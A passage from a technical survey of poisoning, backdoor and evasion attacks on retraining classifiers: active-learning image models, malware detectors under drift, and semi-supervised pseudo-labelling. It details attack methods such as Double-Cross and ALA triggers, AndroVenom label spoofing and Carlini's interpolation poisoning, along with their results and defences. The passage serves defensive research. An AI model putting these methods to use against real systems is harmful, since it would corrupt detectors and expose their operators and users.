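The Double-Cross attack of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues plants a backdoor, so the model has to keep working well on inputs that don't trigger it. The attacker doesn't know the model's design or parameters, but can send it inputs, see its answers, and submit unlabelled images for possible retraining. The attack has a grey-box version, in which the attacker also knows the acquisition function, and a black-box version, in which the attacker doesn't.

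The model under attack selects an image from a stream for labelling whenever the image's margin is below a threshold. The attacker trains a second network, a generator, to produce a faint noise pattern that gives an image a small margin. In the grey-box case, the generator learns directly from the margins. In the black-box case, it learns from the model's mistakes, because misclassified images often have small margins. The attack is clean-label because the attacker adds the pattern to images that do belong to the target class. After retraining, the attacker puts a stronger version of the pattern on any other image. This version can be more visible because no annotator checks that image.

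Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and on two sets of much smaller images. For those two sets, they report results only for the black-box attack, averaged over all ten target classes.

| Images | Attacker | Attack success rate | Poisoned images used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | grey-box and black-box | over 90% | under 0.1% of the training images |
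| CIFAR-10 | black-box | 67.7% | 28 per round, in a class of 5,000 |
| House numbers | black-box | 48.1% | 283 per round, in classes averaging 7,326 |

The summary of the attack gives only a success rate of over 90%, which doesn't hold for the two smaller sets. Small images leave less room to hide a pattern that also changes the model's answer. The attack on them also took 50 rounds of retraining, with new poisoned images in each. For aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, it used 1,760 poisoned images and succeeded 85% of the time. An outsider would need to keep access and supply images for all 50 rounds.

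On ImageNet, a single round could be enough. In a test with Rottweilers as the target class, 778 poisoned photographs got through selection, among about 1.2 million training images. When the number of poisoned photographs was capped, using 256 in each of two rounds worked better than using 512 in one.

Training one generator for the attack took up to about 520,000 queries to the model, or six days at one query per second. Stopping earlier reduced the number of queries and could still produce a pattern that the model learned, but the pattern was usually easier to see. Each query looks like ordinary use, but half a million from one customer would stand out in many services. An attacker could make the queries harder to spot by spreading them over many accounts, but this would take more work.

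### What paid annotators saw

Most laboratory attacks assume that annotators will label a poisoned image as they would a clean one. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested this assumption in June 2020 on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial platform that selects images and sends them to paid online workers. They attacked their own model to avoid harming anyone else's system.

Three workers labelled each of 1,000 images, 210 of which carried a trigger. They chose from five classes or "unsure", and all the answers came back in less than an hour. Of the poisoned images, 98.1% received the attacker's preferred label, while workers labelled 99.1% of the clean images correctly. No poisoned image received a wrong class, and the remaining few were crayfish that ended up as "unsure", including 3 of the 35 crayfish with the black-box trigger.

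All the poisoned images also passed SageMaker's selection rule, which by default requested labels for images with a margin below 0.5. The researchers had designed their triggers to meet a stricter threshold of 0.3.

This is good evidence that ordinary annotators don't stop this kind of attack, although the labelling task was easy. The five classes were camper vans, Rottweilers, crayfish, hummingbirds and great grey owls, and a person can tell a Rottweiler from a camper van even in a very noisy image. Specialists who examine each image for fine detail might notice more. The workers weren't warned about tampered images, but the platform's guidelines didn't require a warning, so real annotators wouldn't have been warned either.

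The trial covered only selection and labelling. The researchers had measured the effect on the model in their own earlier experiments, and reasoned that the same images with the same labels would have the same effect. They had also built the triggers by querying the same model that they then placed on SageMaker, so the trial doesn't show that an outsider could carry out the whole attack on a company's model.

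### A model trained to ignore small changes

One possible defence, robust training, targets the last of the attacker's tasks. It teaches a model to give the same answer when an image changes slightly, which should make the model ignore a faint trigger. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried the attack on a robustly trained CIFAR-10 model, its success rate was 15.5%, or 23.2% with a stronger trigger, compared with an average of about 68% against ordinary training.

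That is a large reduction, and the triggers that got through were somewhat visible. But robust training lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 95% to 90%. It also protects only against changes up to a chosen size, and raising that limit lowers accuracy further. On ImageNet, the published robust model they considered was at least 20 points less accurate than an ordinary one, so they didn't test the defence there. An operator who turned to active learning to recover a few points lost to distribution shift might not accept such a drop in accuracy.

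### Poisoning the adaptation to shifted data

ALA, an attack by Zhi and colleagues, assumes the white-box access described earlier and targets a deployed model as it adapts to new data. It starts with images of the target class that the model is already uncertain about. For each image, it makes many slightly altered copies, adds the trigger to them, keeps the copy with the highest entropy, and repeats. The search is necessary because the trigger can make the model more confident about an image, which would prevent that image from being selected for labelling.

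The main experiment used CIFAR-10. The researchers corrupted the 10,000 test images with effects such as blur and noise to form the pool, then poisoned 50 of them (0.5%). The model chose 100 images for labelling in each of ten rounds. Entropy sampling selected 29.1% of the poisoned images without the search and 89.4% with it.

The effect on the training set follows from three numbers. If a share $\pi$ of the pool is poisoned, the learner selects a share $r$ of the poisoned items, and the operator labels a share $b$ of the whole pool, then the poisoned share of the labelled items is

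$$\frac{\pi\, r}{b}$$

Here $\pi = 0.005$, $r = 0.894$ and $b = 0.1$, which gives 4.5%. Of the 50 poisoned images in the pool of 10,000, about 45 were among the 1,000 selected. Random selection would have taken about 4 of them.

The poison was far more concentrated in the first round. Almost all the selected poison was among the first 100 labelled images, so about 45% of that batch was poisoned, and every poisoned image belonged to the target class. If the other 55 images were spread evenly over the ten classes, roughly nine in ten of the images with the target label carried the trigger.

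Selection multiplies the poison's share by $r/b$, which is about 9 over the whole experiment and 89 in the first round. For a fixed $r$, the factor grows as the operator labels a smaller part of the pool. Operators who can afford very few labels have the most reason to use active learning, but they are also the most exposed to an attacker who can reliably produce top-scoring items.

The table shows the results after ten rounds, as percentages. The last column is the model's accuracy on clean shifted images.

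| Selection rule | Poison selected | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Margin | 35.5 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Entropy | 89.4 | 43.7 | 55.2 |
| Least confidence | 95.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

The success rates are averages over ten target classes. If the trigger had no effect on the model, an average of 10% of the images would still be assigned to each class, so a rate near 10% means that the attack failed. The attack therefore had a small effect under random selection and a substantial one under entropy selection.

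Margin sampling resisted the attack better than the other two uncertainty rules, probably because the search maximises entropy, which doesn't guarantee a small margin. An attacker who knew the operator used margin sampling could search for small margins instead, so this result doesn't show that margin sampling is safe.

Monitoring the model's accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor, because a model adapted on a clean pool reached 55.0%, about the same as the poisoned models. Entropy sampling may not have been worth using here, since it gave slightly lower accuracy than random selection while taking in ten times as much poison. On a set of clothing pictures, however, it beat random selection by about two points. Because the benefit depends on the data, an operator who hasn't checked whether active selection helps on their own pool may be accepting the risk without any gain in accuracy.

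### The 94% result

Zhi and colleagues report a success rate of up to 94% for their attack, reached on photographs of house numbers with 1% of the pool poisoned. Under random selection, the same attack succeeded 84.4% of the time, so exploiting the acquisition function added about ten percentage points. That difference is uncertain because the success rate under random selection ranged from 74.5% to 84.4% across versions of the poisoned images, although the choice of version should not have affected it.

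The house-number pool held about 26,000 images, and about 260 of them carried the trigger. Random selection picked only about 29 of the triggered images (11%) among its 2,600 labels, but this was enough for a strong backdoor. The model seems to have learned this trigger so easily that the attacker hardly needed to influence selection. In the Double-Cross experiments, however, house numbers were the hardest of the three targets. The two attacks used different triggers, models and training procedures, and these differences evidently affected the results more than the images did.

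Entropy selection increased the attack's success rate over random selection by more when there was half as much poison. The success rate on house numbers was 93.0% under entropy selection and 64.6% under random selection, and on the clothing pictures it was 29.0% and 18.1%. CIFAR-10 gives the clearest evidence that the choice of items itself creates a weakness, with success rates of 43.7% and 16.4%.

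An attack can fail even when its poisoned images are selected, if the trigger is hard to learn. Zhi and colleagues also tried a trigger of a different design. On images of house numbers, at a 1% poisoning rate, entropy sampling selected 67% of the images with this trigger, but the attack's success rate was 10.1%, the same as without poisoning. Placing every poisoned image in the first batch didn't help either.

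### What the ALA experiments assume

In these experiments, Zhi and colleagues corrupted every image in the pool until the model misclassified it. A real pool would also contain many inputs that the model handles correctly, even after a serious shift.

This probably makes the backdoor easier to plant. If a model already recognises a picture of a ship, training it on the label "ship" does little to make it rely on the trigger. If it misclassifies the ship as a lorry, training strengthens its use of features that predict the correct label, and the trigger is one such feature because it appears in every poisoned example. The effect on selection is less clear. A pool full of misclassified images may contain more uncertain ones, which would make it harder for the poisoned images to rank high enough to be selected than in an ordinary pool.

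The attacker also needs to see the whole pool. The stated assumptions let the attacker alter only some of the arriving images, but the procedure ranks every image in the pool by the model's uncertainty to find the best ones to poison. A person on the attacker's side must then pick out those in the target class. A customer who uploads photographs would have to start from their own, which may be much less suitable.

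Zhi and colleagues describe the triggers as imperceptible, but their annotators were simulated and couldn't have noticed one. The search also blurs the already corrupted images, adds noise and changes their brightness. Some of the resulting images might be hard for a person to label, and a wrong label or an "unsure" would remove the image from the attack. The SageMaker trial can't settle this, because its images were larger and cleaner and carried a different kind of trigger.

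### Why one attack needed the parameters and another didn't

Zhi and colleagues also found that poisoned images prepared on one model did not work against another. When the second model had a different design, or the same design with different random starting parameters, the poison selection rate and the attack success rate fell to about the level of random selection. Standard techniques for making such attacks transfer, such as preparing the images on several models at once, made no difference. The researchers found that models with similar accuracy are uncertain about different images.

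Double-Cross succeeded without the target model's parameters, but its black-box attacker had access that the attacker in the transfer test lacked. The Double-Cross attacker could send the target hundreds of thousands of images and see how it classified each one. The generator therefore learned about the target's own decision boundaries and did not have to transfer from another model. The attacker in the transfer test got no answers from the target and had to guess its uncertainty from a stand-in. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked four networks of different sizes, with success rates from 64% to 82%, they trained a new generator for each.

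The selection rules differed too. The Double-Cross experiments selected every image that passed a fixed threshold, whereas ALA's first round selected only the top-ranked 1% of the pool. Wrong answers from the model, the signal that the black-box attacker relies on, would have been of little use in ALA's pool because the model was wrong about every image there. No experiment has swapped these conditions, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the queries and how much from the threshold.

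Feature collision falls between the two. The attacker needs an exact copy of the feature extractor, but not the final classifier's parameters or outputs. If the extractor is public, the attacker can easily obtain a copy.

In every attack that strongly influenced selection, the attacker therefore had access to the target's parameters, its extractor or a very large number of its answers. No outsider who can only upload images has shown comparable control over a ranked pool. Keeping the model private and limiting queries should therefore give an operator some protection, but a few poisoned images may still get through by chance, and about 29 were enough on house numbers.

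Poison tuned to a model may also go out of date quickly. Under margin sampling on CIFAR-10, the learner selected 32.4% of the poisoned images in the first round and only another 3.1% over the next nine, when random selection would have added about 6%. After one round of retraining, the remaining poison was apparently no more likely to be selected than an ordinary image, and perhaps less. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the model's decision boundaries had moved. An operator might exploit this by retraining on trusted data just before each selection, although nobody has tested whether such a small change to the model would be enough. Zhi and colleagues also suggest randomising or combining acquisition functions, which David Miller and colleagues had studied in 2017.

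### Poisoning before or after selection

An attacker who can alter items after the learner has chosen them doesn't need to influence the choice. Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared altering items after selection with poisoning the pool beforehand. The model was a small convolutional network that used uncertainty sampling for 15 rounds of 1,500 labels. Of the two triggers, LIRA adds faint noise to an image and WaNet warps it slightly. The table gives the attack success rate with 1% poison.

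| Images | Trigger | Poisoned before selection | Poisoned after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LIRA | 86.8 | 99.7 |
| Handwritten digits | WaNet | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Traffic signs | LIRA | 53.7 | 75.4 |
| Traffic signs | WaNet | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LIRA | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 51.0 | 89.3 |

Poisoning after selection was more successful in every case, and not simply because the attacker had more poison. For digits and CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the pool beforehand meant poisoning 474 of its 47,400 images. The learner labelled 22,500 images, so random selection would have picked about 225 of the poisoned ones. The attacker who acted after selection also poisoned 225 images, 15 in each of 15 rounds. Poisoning beforehand was less successful, which suggests that uncertainty sampling picked fewer of the poisoned images than random selection would have. Individual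 figures are unstable, though. On digits with LIRA, raising the poison in the pool from 1% to 5% lowered the success rate from 87% to 62%.

Mendez notes that attackers usually have no control over the selected items. The most likely exception is a dishonest contractor, hired for labelling or data collection, who handles the chosen images before training. In this comparison, the attacker apparently also supplied false labels, since the clean-label tests were a separate experiment. A contractor could do that, but an outsider who poisons the pool could not, so the figures for poisoning before selection probably overstate what an outsider would achieve against honest annotators.

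The thesis also calls the loss of accuracy on clean images low. On digits it was under 3 points, but on traffic signs it was 16 to 32 points for poisoning before selection and 9 to 14 points for poisoning afterwards. An operator who measures accuracy would notice a drop that large on traffic signs.

In the clean-label experiment, the attacker could alter only selected images that already belonged to the target class. This limit mattered most for traffic signs, because 1,500 labels spread over 43 classes average only about 35 images per class. With LIRA and a deeper network, the success rate was practically zero on traffic signs and 89% on CIFAR-10. Mendez attributes the weak results to the small number of images available to poison. Even with access to the selected batch, an attacker who can't change labels may therefore depend on how often images from the target class are selected for labelling.

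Zhi and colleagues also tested poisoned images designed to attract selection through a search for higher entropy, unlike those in the comparison of timing. On clothing pictures with one of their triggers, entropy sampling selected 2.0% of the poisoned images before the search, compared with 12.8% for random selection. After the search, entropy sampling selected 62.2%.

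## Tests on dated malware: what happens when the attacker feeds the retraining?

The malware replays described earlier had no attacker who adapts to the detector. Other researchers have added one, who alters programs to get past a detector that keeps retraining. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. It matters for active learning because the altered programs also enter the pool, where the operator may label and train on them. This is the route to poisoning that Chen and colleagues warned about. But an analyst who correctly labels an altered program as malware may also help the detector learn to recognise the attack.

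### Fooling the classifier and staying off the list

An operator who inspects the most unusual programs each month can catch malware that the classifier misses. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) therefore count an attack as successful only if the classifier calls the malware benign and the drift detector leaves it off the inspection list. In most of their tests, the list held 500 of the month's roughly 6,200 Windows programs or 4,100 Android apps. Their attacker knows a random tenth of the original training data, builds stand-in models from it, and looks for one change that works on any malicious program. The change can only add content, because removing content could break the program.

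Larger changes generally fool the classifier more often, but when the drift detector was CADE, changes beyond a certain size lowered the overall success rate. The classifier treats any program on the benign side of a boundary as benign, whereas CADE checks whether the program is close to the centre of a known class. Suppose programs lie along a line, with benign ones centred on 0, malware centred on 10 and the boundary at 5. Moving a malicious program from 10 to 1 gets it past both. Moving it to −8 also fools the classifier, but the program is then 8 units from the nearest centre, so CADE puts it on the list.

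The version of Transcendent in these tests measures how far a program lies from the boundary. A program at −8 is 13 units away and looks firmly benign, so an overshoot that CADE would catch can get past Transcendent. An attacker who doesn't know which drift detector the operator uses therefore doesn't know how large a change to make.

### Why more poison can work less well

Yang and colleagues also tested a clean-label backdoor, in which the attacker adds a trigger first to benign programs and later to malware. For the attack to work, the drift detector has to select the benign programs, so that the operator retrains both the classifier and the detector on them. The retrained detector then has to not select the malware with the same trigger.

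With CADE, adding more poisoned programs could lower the attack's overall success rate. CADE's encoder compresses each program to a point, and a second network has to reconstruct the program from that point, so different programs need different points. As the number of poisoned programs grows, the space near the benign centre becomes too crowded to keep them apart, and the encoder learns to place programs with the trigger further out. It then places malware with the trigger there too, which makes that malware look unusual. Yang and colleagues found the effect strongest on Android apps, which have many more features to reconstruct.

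In these tests, the researchers inserted the most unusual poisoned programs directly into the training set, with no unpoisoned new programs, so the poisoned programs did not have to compete for selection. The researchers also measured success on malware from the original training data, so the results are weak evidence of whether a trigger would hide a new malware family.

### Retraining on malware that got through

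In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) did make attacked programs compete for selection. They used 224,965 Android apps from Google's app store, about a tenth of them malicious. Each detector trained on the apps from 2021, then received labels every month for the 400 apps on which it was least confident. The reported results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

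The attacker hides malware by adding pieces of code from harmless apps, which leaves the malicious behaviour intact. One attacker added pieces at random and saw only the detector's verdicts. Against detectors with no built-in guarantee against additions, this attacker got through an average of 62% of the malware they had previously detected. A white-box attacker, who chose the pieces that lowered the detector's score most, got 96% through. Both figures come from a stress test that allowed many additions per app and did not feed the altered apps back into training.

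In the feedback tests, the white-box attacker altered every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, and each altered app replaced the original in the pool. In one variant, the attacker stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as benign. In the other, the attacker kept going until the detector was also confident enough that it would probably not select the app for labelling.

The table gives the F1 score in each setting, followed by the percentage of detected malware that the white-box attacker got through.

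| Detector | No attack | Attack, no feedback | Attack with feedback | Feedback, avoiding selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, a linear model | 30.5 | 0.0 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 0.0 / 100 | 7.5 / 80 | 7.1 / 73 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 38.1 | 0.5 / 100 | 7.2 / 83 | 2.8 / 91 |
| TIF, a neural network | 39.6 | 0.0 / 100 | 1.9 / 97 | 0.4 / 99 |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | 37.5 | 0.0 / 100 | 17.4 / 55 | 17.7 / 50 |
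| RAMDA, built to resist evasion | 36.3 | 15.2 / 64 | 25.2 / 36 | 25.8 / 34 |
| DRMD, trained by reinforcement learning | 43.6 | 0.0 / 100 | 32.3 / 26 | 34.1 / 21 |
| Max-pooled model without the guarantee | **48.1** | 2.3 / 97 | 36.7 / 25 | 30.3 / 25 |
| MonoGBT, monotone decision trees | 23.9 | 23.9 / 0 | 23.9 / 0 | 23.9 / 0 |
| MalSets, max-pooled and monotone | 38.4 | **38.4 / 0** | **38.4 / 0** | **38.4 / 0** |

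All the scores are low even without an attack, partly because two antivirus flags were enough to count an app as malware, which brings in many borderline cases. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that, on the same collection, detectors missed 64% of 2022 malware when two flags were required and 47% when four were required.

Retraining on the altered malware made some detectors much harder to evade. The share of DRMD's detections lost to the attack fell from 100% to about a quarter, even though the attacker could tailor each month's malware to the current model. Its F1 under attack was 32.3, still well below the 43.6 it reached without an attack.

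Other detectors learned almost nothing. Drebin probably never recovered because it is a linear model, which gives each feature a single weight and so can't learn that a harmless piece of code is suspicious only alongside certain other features. Linearity can't be the whole explanation, though, because TIF is a neural network and did nearly as badly.

Trying to avoid selection had a limited effect. It lowered the F1 of the max-pooled model without the guarantee by six points and that of Chen and colleagues' method by four, but DRMD and DeepDrebin did about as well as before. The attacker had to estimate the selection threshold from the previous six months, so some altered apps may still have reached the analysts.

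### A score that additions cannot lower

Herzog and colleagues propose MalSets, a detector that doesn't need training on this attack because adding content to an app can't lower its malware score. An ordinary linear detector sums the contributions of an app's features, so harmless features can offset suspicious ones. If the suspicious features contribute +4 and each harmless feature contributes −0.5, adding nine harmless features brings the total to −0.5, and the detector classifies the app as benign.

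MalSets instead converts each feature $s$ of an app into a list of numbers $\phi_j(s)$, none of them negative. For each position $j$ in the list, it keeps only the largest value found anywhere in the app, which is called max pooling. The malware score is then a weighted sum of these maxima:

$$f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \geq 0$$

where $S$ is the set of the app's features. Adding a feature can raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Since no weight is negative, the score can't fall either, a property called monotonicity.

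Suppose an app has two features with values (3, 0) and (1, 2), and the weights are 1 and 0.5. The maxima are (3, 2), and with $b = 0$ the score is 4. Adding a harmless feature with values (0, 1) leaves the score at 4, but adding one with values (0, 5) raises it to 5.5.

Neither max pooling nor non-negative weights in the last layer is enough alone. With max pooling but unrestricted weights, the white-box attacker still got 97% of detected malware through by raising the maxima that count towards "benign". When only the last layer of DeepDrebin had non-negative weights, the attacker got all of it through, because added features could still cancel suspicious ones in earlier layers.

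The guarantee weakens detection, because a monotone detector can't treat any feature as evidence that an app is benign. The max-pooled model lost about a fifth of its F1 without an attack, and a comparable tree-based detector lost more than a third. MalSets loses less partly because it can use any feature, including new ones. The other detectors use a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 85% of the distinct features in the later apps never appeared in 2021.

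Whether the guarantee is worth having depends on how common the attack is. MalSets was ten points worse than the same model without the guarantee when nobody attacked, and two to eight points better when attacked apps entered retraining. In that experiment, the attacker altered every malicious app for three years. If only a few malware authors altered their apps this way, the model without the guarantee might do better overall.

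The guarantee covers only attacks that add content to an app. An attacker who could remove or disguise the suspicious content might lower the score, but Herzog and colleagues excluded such attacks. The guarantee also applies to only one trained model at a time, and the weights change with each retraining. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might poison MalSets by adding suspicious features to benign apps. Analysts would correctly label these apps benign, and the model might learn to give the features less weight. If the first weight in the example fell from 1 to 0.2, the score of the original, unchanged malware would drop from 4 to 1.6.

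### Training on attacks on purpose

An operator can also create altered malware and train on it before an attacker uses it, which is called adversarial training. Ordinary retraining gives only a little protection. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested Android detectors on apps from 2008 to 2020, using attacks prepared on a simple stand-in model. Accuracy on altered apps fell as the gap between training and test years grew. Retraining on unaltered apps from all earlier years reduced this loss but did not remove it.

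*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) applies adversarial training to AdvDA, a detector designed to adapt to new malware with few labels. AdvDA learns features that look alike in old and new programs, so that old labels remain useful. The researchers trained it on Windows programs from March to May 2024 plus 500 randomly chosen programs from the latest month, then tested it on programs from the next month. They did this for five successive months.

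Li and colleagues used two attacks, one white-box and one they call black-box. The white-box attack changes the image that AdvDA makes from a program's contents, without ensuring that any working program would produce the changed image. The other attack, MalGuise, rearranges real programs while keeping them working. Its attacker sees the detector's confidence scores, so it is grey-box in the terms used here.

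The first three columns show the percentage of detected malware that each attack got past the detector, and the last shows the percentage of unaltered malware that the detector caught.

| Training | White-box, small changes | White-box, larger changes | MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| Small white-box changes, old and new programs | 3.2 | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
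| MalGuise, new programs only | 100 | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| MalGuise, old and new programs | 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

Each defence worked against the attack it was trained on and failed against the other. Training on small white-box changes didn't protect well against larger ones. Training on larger changes cut the success rate of those larger changes to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

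More adversarial training could also harm the detector. When Li and colleagues used MalGuise to alter the old malware as well as the new, the detector missed more than two thirds of ordinary malware. The altered programs had replaced the originals in training, and the researchers suggest that the resulting training data resembled neither ordinary malware nor the new month's programs.

The undefended detector probably did well against MalGuise because of its design. AdvDA converts each program into an image and processes it with a network that was originally trained on photographs and tends to ignore small local changes. MalGuise got more than 90% of malware past another detector, which reads a program's raw bytes.

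Later retraining can also undo this protection. McFadden and colleagues trained Android detectors on malware altered to evade detection, then updated them by ordinary active learning. The updates restored the accuracy lost to drift but made the detectors easier to evade again. When the researchers also altered each period's newly collected malware and added the altered versions to the training set, the detectors kept both their accuracy and their resistance. An operator who hardens a detector once and then retrains only on newly collected samples may therefore lose the protection without noticing, because tests on unaltered malware will show an improvement.

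### Recovering from wrong labels

All of this assumes correct labels. Wrong labels in the original training set do less lasting damage if later labels are right. In *RPAL*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2023) reversed some of the labels on Android apps from 2014, then used uncertainty sampling on apps from 2015 and 2016. They counted a detector as recovered once its F1 score was within 0.02 of the score of a detector never trained on the wrong labels.

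Given labels for 8% of each month's apps, a detector using a standard feature set recovered after 7 months when 2% of its original labels were wrong and after 14 months when 8% were wrong. With 16% wrong, it hadn't recovered after two years. When the number of new labels was doubled, the detector recovered after 19 months with 16% of the original labels wrong, but still took 14 months with 8% wrong.

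*The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer test with three types of model and a looser margin of 0.05. Recovery took nine months on average, and the detectors then stayed within the margin for 70% of the remaining months. In both tests, recovery means catching up with a detector that is itself affected by drift, not returning to the original accuracy. The attacker also acts only once, and every later label is correct.

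### Corrupting labels through antivirus engines

Many researchers and companies take their labels from antivirus engines on VirusTotal instead of asking an analyst for each one. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) shows how an outsider could exploit this through label spoofing, using a method called AndroVenom. The attacker places a file that the engines already recognise as malicious inside a harmless app, where it does nothing. The engines detect the file, and the whole app gets a malware label. Common malware detectors don't analyse the part of the app that holds the file, so they receive the features of a harmless app with the label "malware".

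They uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal. All 160 were flagged as malware, by an average of 13 of the 62 engines. As a control, they repackaged 20,284 harmless apps without adding the file, and no engine flagged any of them. This is strong evidence that an outsider can produce false labels on a real service.

How many of these labels would enter a training set depends on the operator's rule. In Herzog and colleagues' data, two flags were enough to count an app as malware, so an app with thirteen would easily qualify. Chen and colleagues' stricter rule for AndroZoo, which required at least 16 flags for malware, would have left out most of the spoofed apps.

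The researchers simulated the effect on detectors to avoid polluting public data. They used about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, and falsely labelled some of the harmless ones as malware. The table shows the percentage of malware caught when each detector is allowed to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless apps.

| Share of training set with false labels | Linear model | Boosted trees | Neural network |
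|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 96.5 | 90.3 |
| 1% | 91.4 | 96.0 | 88.3 |
| 10% | 74.6 | 94.1 | 56.6 |
| 20% | 57.3 | 91.3 | 46.7 |

At this false-alarm rate, 1% poison lowered performance by two points at most, although Lan and colleagues say that amount is enough to make detectors unusable. The neural network lost about 12 points when the false-alarm limit was 0.1%, but its results at that limit also varied by about 13 points between runs. An attacker would have to spoof thousands of apps to do serious damage, and even then the boosted trees still performed fairly well.

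An attack on one chosen app needs far less poisoned data. The researchers created five slightly different versions of TikTok and labelled them malware, which made up 0.015% of the training data. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the linear model and the boosted trees then flagged the real TikTok in every run, and the neural network flagged it in 80% of runs. Overall accuracy barely changed. At the stricter 0.1% rate, the linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 mislabelled versions.

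One defence removes training items whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. It did little against this attack at the 1% rate, probably because the false versions are one another's neighbours. It also removed useful data. Even without an attack, it cut the share of malware caught at the 0.1% rate from 59% to 35% or less on one set of features.

Lan and colleagues split their apps at random rather than by date, and they put the spoofed apps directly into the training set. Under uncertainty sampling, many of these apps might never get a label, because they have the features of ordinary harmless apps and a working detector should classify them as benign with high confidence. An operator who trains on every app with a VirusTotal verdict would lack this accidental protection. The protection might also weaken after the first false label enters the training set, because the detector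 would then be less confident about the remaining versions of the same app.

### When retraining helps the attacker

The studies give their attackers very different access to the training set:

| Study | Labels | What the attacker knows | How attacked items enter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Correct | A tenth of the training data | The researchers insert them |
| Herzog and colleagues, feedback tests | Correct | The whole model | The detector selects them |
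| Li and colleagues | Correct | The whole model, or its confidence scores | The operator creates them |
| McFadden and colleagues (2023) | Wrong at first, then correct | Nothing about the model | They are in the original data |
| Lan and colleagues | Wrong, through antivirus engines | What the engines flag and the features omit | The researchers insert them |

Correct labels don't guarantee that retraining helps the operator. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, analysts label disguised malware as malware, so the detector learns to disregard the disguise. In Yang and colleagues' backdoor attack, analysts correctly label harmless programs with a trigger as harmless, so the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a program is harmless. An attacker who wants to influence training would therefore submit harmless programs with the trigger and withhold the malware until after retraining.

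None of these experiments tests that attacker under realistic selection. Herzog and colleagues' altered apps compete for 400 labels a month, but their attacker is trying to evade the detector, not poison it. Yang and colleagues' attacker does try to poison the detector, but doesn't have to get its apps selected for labelling. The missing test would replay dated apps month by month as the detector changes, with harmless apps that contain a trigger competing against genuine new apps for an analyst's time.

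## Experiments on models that learn from the pool without human labels

In the attacks described so far, the labels came from outside the model, from an annotator, an antivirus engine, or a stored answer that stood in for an annotator. Many systems use no outside labels for some or all of their new data, because labels cost money and can come too late. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) point out in *ADAPT* that malware analysts and automated testing services can't keep up with each day's submissions, so users stay exposed to new malware while its label is pending. A self-driving car has even less time, because it has to classify a road sign before reaching it.

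Models that learn from the pool without human labels learn from their own predictions. In semi-supervised learning, the operator trains the model on a small set of human labels plus pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions, for a large unlabelled pool. FixMatch, a widely used method, makes a lightly altered copy of each unlabelled image and uses the model's prediction for that copy as the label if the confidence is high enough. It then trains the model to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. With human labels for only 250 of 50,000 training images, FixMatch reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

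Pseudo-labelling trains a model on the items it classifies most confidently, whereas uncertainty sampling selects those it classifies least confidently. Some systems do both, such as SageMaker, which automatically labels the images its model classifies confidently and sends the rest to workers. With pseudo-labelling, an attacker's item can enter training without being seen by a person or confusing the model. But the attacker can't choose the item's label, which depends on what the model predicts at that point in training.

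### How a false label spreads

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) shows how an attacker can make a model generate a wrong label for its own training. The attacker wants the model to classify one particular image, say a photograph of a dog, as a bird. They add the photograph to the pool, along with a series of intermediate images that lead gradually from a labelled photograph of a bird to the dog. Without the intermediate images, the model would label the photograph correctly, because it learns what dogs look like from other images.

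The model first learns the labelled bird image. Networks usually give similar outputs for similar images, so the model also becomes more confident that the next image in the series is a bird. Once its confidence is high enough, it trains on that image with the label "bird", which raises its confidence on the image after it. In one training run, the model had learned the labelled end of the series after ten passes through the data, and it began to label images at the dog's end as birds at about the eightieth pass.

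Carlini tested three leading semi-supervised methods on three image collections. Averaged over these tests, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when 0.1% of the unlabelled images were poisoned and 91% of the time at 0.5%. Each combination had only eight attempts, so the individual rates are rough. In a larger experiment with 1,600 models and shortened training, the attack succeeded 51% of the time, with rates ranging from 25% for the target label "horse" to 85% for "bird" and "cat".

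The attacker in the main tests knew the training method, the type of network and at least one labelled image. An attacker with no labelled image got the model to produce the chosen label about half the time at 1% poison. Knowing the model's starting parameters made the attack easier. Carlini trained a model on half of the unlabelled data, gave its parameters to the attacker, and continued training on the other half with 0.1% poison, and the attack succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. A deployed model that adapts to new data is in a similar situation if the attacker has a copy of it.

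More accurate semi-supervised methods were easier to poison, because they learned more from the unlabelled data, including the attacker's part of it. Older methods with about 60% accuracy rarely learned the false label, and the newer ones became less vulnerable when Carlini deliberately made them less accurate.

Extra human labels elsewhere in the data did not reliably protect against the attack. When the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images rose from 40 to 4,000, the attack's success rate against a method called MixMatch fell from five in eight to one in eight. Against FixMatch, the attack succeeded seven times in eight with either number of labels.

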